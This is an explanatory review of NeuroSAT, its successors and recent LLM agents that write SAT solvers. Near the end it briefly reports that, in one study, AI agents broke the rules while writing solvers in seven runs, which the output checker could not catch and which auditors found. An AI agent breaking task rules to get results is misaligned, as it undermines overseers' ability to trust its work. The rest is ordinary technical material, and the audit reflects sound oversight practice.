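NeuroSAT's "solvable" answers deserve more trust than its "unsolvable" ones when the decoder produces an assignment that can be checked. If the assignment satisfies every clause, the problem is solvable, however unreliable the network may be. In this respect a decoded solution is like Certigrad's proof. The check also guards against wrong "solvable" answers, because no assignment could pass on the 4% of unsolvable problems that NeuroSAT called solvable.

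An answer of "unsolvable" comes with no proof to check and means only that the search has not found a solution so far. Half the problems in the 40-variable test were solvable, so the reported rates imply that after 26 rounds about 95% of the "solvable" answers were right, but only about 78% of the "unsolvable" ones were.

The second figure gets worse on larger problems. Suppose half of a set of 200-variable problems are solvable, and NeuroSAT answers "solvable" only for the quarter of those that it solves. Its "unsolvable" answers would then be right about 57% of the time, little better than chance. Running it for more rounds might help, but failing to find a solution would still not prove that none exists.

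Conflict-driven solvers can supply that proof by recording the steps that lead to a contradiction in a standard format that a separate program can check.

### Planted contradictions

Selsam and colleagues then trained the same design to recognize unsolvable problems and called the result NeuroUNSAT. In its training data, every unsolvable problem contained a small unsat core, a subset of clauses that already contradict one another. There were only three such cores, each with three to nine clauses.

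Two of them are based on the fact that more pigeons than holes cannot fit if each hole holds only one pigeon. For two pigeons and one hole, let x1 mean that the first pigeon is in the hole and x2 that the second is. The clauses are "x1", "x2" and "not x1 or not x2". Any two of these can be true together, but not all three.

To make a training pair, the researchers first flipped one literal in a core so that it no longer contradicted itself. They added random clauses until the formula became unsolvable, then flipped a literal in the last clause to get the solvable problem. Restoring the core's original literal produced the unsolvable twin. As in SR(n), the twins differed in a single literal.

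NeuroUNSAT classified every test problem correctly. Its votes became strongly negative when it detected a core, and in 98% of cases the literals in the core formed their own cluster. If a contradiction involves only a few variables, knowing which ones can make it easier for a conventional solver to build a proof.

The perfect score is less impressive because the test problems contained the same three cores as the training problems. The authors did not expect the network to recognize others. As far as they knew, it was "simply memorizing a collection of specific subgraphs", and they saw no evidence that it had learned a general method for proving that problems have no solution.

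The experiment is still useful for interpreting NeuroSAT because the same architecture learned to spot patterns when the data contained recurring ones and to search when it didn't. The paper also briefly describes training the network to predict, for each literal, whether some solution makes it true. The network was highly accurate and gave reasonable predictions within a few rounds, but showed no sudden shift. NeuroSAT therefore learned to search because of its particular data and training goal, not because this kind of network always does.

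### The claim and the concessions

Selsam and colleagues wrote that their work had "definitively established" that neural networks can learn discrete search without a hard-coded search procedure. Discrete search means looking through separate possibilities, such as assignments of true and false, for one that meets exact conditions.

There is strong evidence that NeuroSAT learned to search, in a modest sense of the word. The network produced solutions that nobody had shown it, its candidates improved from round to round, and it solved more problems when it ran longer. The phrase "without a hard-coded search procedure" is also accurate, although the network's designers built in a lot of structure. They chose the graph of literals and clauses, linked each literal to its negation, made the network repeat the same update, and designed training data that left few shortcuts. The claim that the network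 learned to search does not extend to systematic search, which covers every possibility and can establish that there is no solution.

Selsam and colleagues presented the paper as a poster at ICLR 2019, another machine learning conference. Its three reviewers each rated it 7, slightly above the average of 6.6 for accepted papers, according to *Crawl and Visualize ICLR 2019 OpenReview Data* (shaohua0116, 2018). These ratings indicate a solid reception but do not show whether "definitively" was justified.

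The authors were much more cautious about practical value. They conceded that NeuroSAT was unreliable and saw no obvious path to beating the best solvers. They considered training on harder problems or having a network guide decisions inside a conventional solver, though they doubted that NeuroSAT offered any useful information before it found a solution. They remained "cautiously optimistic" that a descendant would one day improve on the state of the art. In the second half of his thesis, Selsam pursued guidance by training a simplified version of the network to suggest which variables a conventional solver should try next.

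## Later tests of what networks like NeuroSAT learn

The 2019 experiments did not show what kind of search NeuroSAT had learned, or whether a network like it could help the solvers that engineers use. Other researchers have since rebuilt the network, examined its vectors and combined similar networks with working solvers. More recently, language models have made it possible to have AI write the solver instead.

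### Local search without backtracking

In *G4SATBench*, Li, Guo and Si (2023) rebuilt NeuroSAT and three other graph networks under the same settings. They used seven problem families: the SR problems from the NeuroSAT paper, random formulas with three literals per clause, two families that imitate industrial problems, and clique, dominating-set and vertex-cover problems.

NeuroSAT classified 96% of the easy SR problems correctly and 78% of the medium ones. The 96% is not an improvement on the original 85%, because the easy problems have between 10 and 40 variables, while those in the original test all had 40. The medium problems have 40 to 200 variables, and no other network scored higher on them. On the other six medium families, NeuroSAT scored between 85% and almost 100%. Li and colleagues attribute the difficulty of SR to its pairs of nearly identical problems. Networks trained on SR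 also did better on unfamiliar families than networks trained on the other families, which supports the original choice of training data.

Li and colleagues then tested whether the networks behave like conflict-driven solvers. They ran CaDiCaL, a leading solver of that kind, on each problem and added to the formula as many as 1,000 of the clauses CaDiCaL had learned. A backtracking solver can finish such a problem in a few steps. NeuroSAT, after training on ordinary problems, still misclassified about 15% of the medium SR problems with added clauses. When it trained on problems with added clauses, it made no mistakes, but CaDiCaL had already done the hard part of solving them. Training the network to also give a formula similar vectors with and without the learned clauses raised its accuracy on SR problems by less than one percentage point.

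The networks' behavior fits local search much better. Li and colleagues decoded an assignment after every round, as Selsam had done in his thesis. Like him, they saw large changes give way to small ones as the number of unsatisfied clauses fell. This resembles GSAT, an early local search program that always makes whichever change leaves the fewest clauses unsatisfied. But GSAT changes one variable at a time and breaks ties at random, whereas the networks change several at once and can stay stuck on a wrong assignment.

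Selsam had suggested that randomness might help NeuroSAT when it gets stuck. Li and colleagues tried random starting vectors, which changed NeuroSAT's accuracy by little more than one percentage point. Randomness during the search might help more, since that is when the network gets stuck.

They also compared NeuroSAT with ordinary local search, a comparison missing from the 2019 paper. They used Sparrow, a strong local search solver, and a version of NeuroSAT trained to output solutions instead of yes-or-no answers. The table gives the share of solvable problems that each method solved.

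| Method | Easy SR | Medium SR |
|---|---|---|
| NeuroSAT, 32 rounds | 80% | 37% |
| Sparrow, 32 changes | 56% | 2% |
| Sparrow, no limit | 100% | 100% |
| CaDiCaL, no limit | 100% | 100% |

The limit of 32 favors NeuroSAT, which can change many variables in one round. Without the limit, Sparrow took about 0.013 seconds per medium problem, compared with 0.008 for NeuroSAT on a GPU. Sparrow and CaDiCaL also solved every solvable graph puzzle in the benchmark. NeuroSAT's 85% on graph puzzles in 2019 therefore probably came from a real but mediocre search.

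### What the vectors keep track of

In *Concept Learning in the Wild*, Shoham, Cohen and colleagues (2024) examined NeuroSAT's vectors to find the procedure it had learned. They ran the network for 500 rounds on solvable random formulas with three literals per clause and 500 to 2,000 variables. Nearly all the variation among the vectors lay along two directions. A literal's position along the main direction indicated its current truth value, and the literal's negation was usually on the opposite side.

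After one round, the assignment was a majority vote, in which a variable counted as true if it appeared more often plain than negated. This was almost inevitable because all the clauses have three literals and start with the same vector, so after one round a literal's vector can depend only on how many clauses contain it.

In later rounds, the vectors also tracked what Shoham and colleagues call support. A variable supports a clause if it alone makes the clause true. In (x or not y or not z), with all three variables true, x supports the clause, and changing x would break it. A variable's support is the number of clauses it supports. WalkSAT uses the same number to look for the change that breaks the fewest clauses.

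From about round 30, NeuroSAT changed fewer than two variables per round on average, and it was most likely to change those with the least support. In successful runs on the denser formulas, 81% of the variables with no support had vectors in the expected range, compared with 60% or fewer in failed runs.

Shoham and colleagues condensed this into a short algorithm that starts from the majority vote, works out each variable's support, and keeps changing variables with little support. They warn that it is not an exact copy of NeuroSAT. In particular, they do not explain the first 30 rounds, when the network changes tens of variables at a time and gets closer to a solution.

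The evidence that NeuroSAT uses support is mostly correlational, but WalkSAT found solutions about 1.5 times faster when its rule was changed to favor variables with a support of 0 or 1. A network with 91% fewer parameters, trained to imitate NeuroSAT's vectors, also tracked support. The paper describes this network's performance as equal to NeuroSAT's, but in the detailed results it solved only 16% of the hardest random formulas, against 43% for NeuroSAT. The concepts identified in the paper may therefore not explain NeuroSAT's whole procedure.

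Those hardest formulas had 4.25 clauses per variable, just below the point at which large random formulas of this kind stop having solutions. NeuroSAT solved all the formulas with up to 3.8 clauses per variable. These were easier than the 200-variable SR problems of which it solved 25% in 2019, because a random formula with few clauses per variable usually has many solutions, whereas changing one literal can make a solvable SR problem unsolvable.

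The 2019 claim that a network can learn discrete search therefore holds up, but the search is local. Neither group found signs that NeuroSAT works through all the possibilities.

### Why "unsolvable" is harder to learn

A conflict-driven solver adds a clause to the formula after each dead end. NeuroSAT's graph stays fixed throughout a run, so it has no node for a new clause. Li and colleagues connect their results with a 2019 argument by Ziliang Chen and Zhanfu Yang that networks on a fixed graph may be unable to reproduce such a search exactly. Memory is another obstacle, because the network has only one vector, plus its memory, for each literal and clause, and the proofs can be exponentially long.

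NeuroSAT can still sometimes locate a contradiction. Shoham and colleagues took formulas with 1,000 variables and 15,000 clauses, and in each chose three variables that each have the same value in every solution. They then added a clause requiring at least one of the three to take the opposite value, so the formula had no solution. Those three variables stood out in NeuroSAT's vectors, which the researchers judged by eye from 100 plots. This gives a clue to where the conflict lies but does not prove it.

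Networks can also be trained to write proofs. In one later design, a graph network with an attention mechanism builds a proof by repeatedly combining two clauses into a new one, as a conflict-driven solver does at a dead end. A simple program can check each step. If the network finds a shorter proof than the one in its training data, the new proof replaces the old one. Its developers report that learning to prove takes far fewer training examples than learning to predict whether a solution exists. But each example contains much more information than NeuroSAT's single bit, so the result does not extend the 2019 claim about learning from yes-or-no labels.

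### NeuroCore and the random baseline

In *Guiding High-Performance SAT Solvers with Unsat-Core Predictions*, Selsam and Bjørner (2019) used NeuroCore, a simplified NeuroSAT, to test whether a network that cannot finish a proof could still help a solver that can. Liang is not an author, though they thank him and Dill for discussions.

The solvers they modified keep a score for every variable and try the one with the highest score next. After t conflicts, the score of variable x is

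score(x, t) = Σ ρ^(t − i), summed over the conflicts i that involved x

where ρ is a number below 1. MiniSat uses 0.95, so a conflict ten steps back adds about 0.6 to the score and one a hundred steps back adds only 0.006. The solver therefore concentrates on variables that have caused trouble recently.

NeuroCore predicts which variables belong to an unsat core. Selsam and Bjørner trained it on more than 150,000 unsolvable problems, with a label for every variable. A query on an industrial problem can take a second or more, while a solver makes tens of thousands of assignments per second, so querying the network at every choice would be far too slow. Instead, MiniSat queried it every 100 seconds, replaced all its variable scores with the network's predictions, and updated them in the usual way afterward. The effect of the new scores faded within a fraction of a second, but by then they could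 have moved the search to a different part of the problem.

They tested three solvers on the 400 problems of the 2018 SAT Competition, and also tested Glucose on 303 hard scheduling problems. The table shows how many problems each solver solved.

| Solver and problems | Unmodified | With NeuroCore | With random scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniSat, competition | 187 | 205 (10% more) | no valid test |
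| Glucose, competition | 186 | 206 (11% more) | 206 |
| Z3, competition | 161 | 170 (6% more) | not reported |
| Glucose, scheduling | baseline | 20% more | 2.5% fewer |

Nearly all the gain in the MiniSat result came from solvable problems, which rose from 109 to 125, while unsolvable ones rose only from 78 to 80. This was odd from the start, because solvable problems have no unsat cores for the network to predict.

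The last column of the table suggests an explanation. To test whether the predictions mattered, Selsam and Bjørner replaced them with random numbers and kept the rest of the method the same. In an earlier version of the paper, they reported that random scores severely hurt MiniSat's performance. Alvaro Sanchez then alerted them to a mistake in their code, which had reset the scores at every choice instead of periodically. The mistake resembled the bugs that the Certigrad paper had warned about, because the program kept running and gave a believable result.

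With the mistake fixed, random scores helped Glucose exactly as much as NeuroCore did on the competition problems. Selsam and Bjørner concluded that most, if not all, of the benefit on those problems came from periodically resetting the scores.

The scheduling result passes this test, since random scores made Glucose slightly worse on those problems. But the training data included easier pieces of the same scheduling problems, so the result is evidence that a network can help with a kind of problem it has trained on, not that it can guide a solver on arbitrary problems. The authors also acknowledge that some simple hand-written rule might do as well.

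Han (2020), in *Enhancing SAT solvers with glue variable predictions*, listed the random-baseline result among NeuroCore's weaknesses, along with its need for GPUs and its use of older solvers. Han's smaller network runs on a CPU and guides the solver CaDiCaL. It predicts which variables will appear in "glue clauses", learned clauses that are especially useful to a solver.

Han measured average solving time, counting each unsolved problem as twice the time limit. On the 2018 competition problems, the network improved this score by 1.7% over plain CaDiCaL and by 3.0% over CaDiCaL with random scores. On the 2019 problems, the margins were 1.4% and 1.7%. The gains are small, but first and second place in the three preceding competitions had differed by only 1.15% on average. CaDiCaL did slightly worse with random scores than without them, so the benefit Glucose got from them does not carry over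 to every solver.

A later network for Kissat, another leading solver, takes even less compute because it runs only once, before the search begins. On the 2022 and 2023 competition problems, Kissat with this network beat both plain Kissat and a version with random predictions more often than it lost to them.

### Language models as solvers and as programmers

A language model can attempt a SAT problem by reasoning in writing, doing the search itself. *Satisfiability Solving with LLMs* (2026) studies this for formulas with two or three literals per clause. The paper says that conventional solvers are efficient but require problems in a formal format, and that translating a problem into that format takes expertise. It also hypothesizes that a model's performance on SAT is an upper bound on its performance on many other tasks with constraints. If the model answers only "unsolvable", there is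 nothing to check, as with NeuroSAT.

Selsam and colleagues had hoped that a descendant of NeuroSAT would one day improve on the best solvers. The strongest recent results come instead from language models that write code for a solver, which then does the searching. *Discovering heuristics in a complex SAT solver with large language models* (2025) presents AutoModSAT. Its developers first rewrote a solver as separate modules, because the tangled code of existing solvers is hard to improve piece by piece. A language model then proposed new versions of the rules the solver uses to make choices. The modular solver was initially slower than CaDiCaL and Kissat, but the versions with the new rules outperformed leading solvers on several sets of problems.

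In *Autonomous Code Evolution Meets NP-Completeness* (2025), Yu, Rongjian Liang of NVIDIA and colleagues let AI agents edit entire solvers. The agents started from five solvers from the 2024 competition. In each of 70 cycles, one agent planned changes and another made them. The system then tested the new solver for correctness and speed on the 2024 problems. It threw out four versions that gave wrong answers or invalid proofs, and eleven that crashed on some problems.

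The three best solvers solved 347, 345 and 344 of the 2025 competition problems, which the agents had not used. The top two entrants in that competition solved 334 and 331 when Yu and colleagues ran them on the same machines. Yu and colleagues call those entrants human-designed, but the winner's developers had used a language model to improve existing code, according to Green, Le Goues and Brown (2026) in *The Case for Automated Hyperspecialization*.

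Green and colleagues had agents write new solvers from scratch, each for a single family of problems. They took 189 families from a public database and gave 80% of the problems in each to an agent running GPT-5.6 Sol, which had up to two hours of working time. They then tested its solvers on the remaining problems. A solver cost $37 on average. For comparison, they picked whichever of four recent competition winners did best on each family's training problems. By a measure like Han's, the new solvers scored 12 times better on average, or 5 times better when the time to check their answers counted too. They beat the chosen competition winner on 121 of the 189 families.

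Many of these programs recognize the problem that a formula encodes and use a method made for it. One detects that the clauses describe rooks on a chessboard and shows that there are more rooks than the rows can hold. The pigeonhole contradictions that NeuroUNSAT memorized rest on the same counting argument.

Each program must output a solution or a proof, which a formally verified checker examines, so nobody has to trust the generated code. But the checker cannot detect whether an agent broke the rules while writing the program. Green and colleagues therefore audited every run, found seven in which an agent had broken the rules, and ran those again.

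Specialization can also hurt performance. On one family of problems, the new solver scored about 10,000 times worse than the competition winner. The test problems included a formula with renamed variables and reordered clauses, and the agent's training had included nothing like it. NeuroSAT's design prevents this particular failure, because neither change affects its answer.

Green and colleagues also built a general-purpose solver from more than a hundred of their prototypes, and it won the SAT track of the 2026 SAT Competition. They had less success with specialized solvers for five real systems, such as tools for checking circuits and software. These beat the existing solver on new tasks in only two of the five. The existing solvers had some advantages. Several run without producing proofs, and some reuse work from one problem to the next, which the specialized solvers could not yet do.
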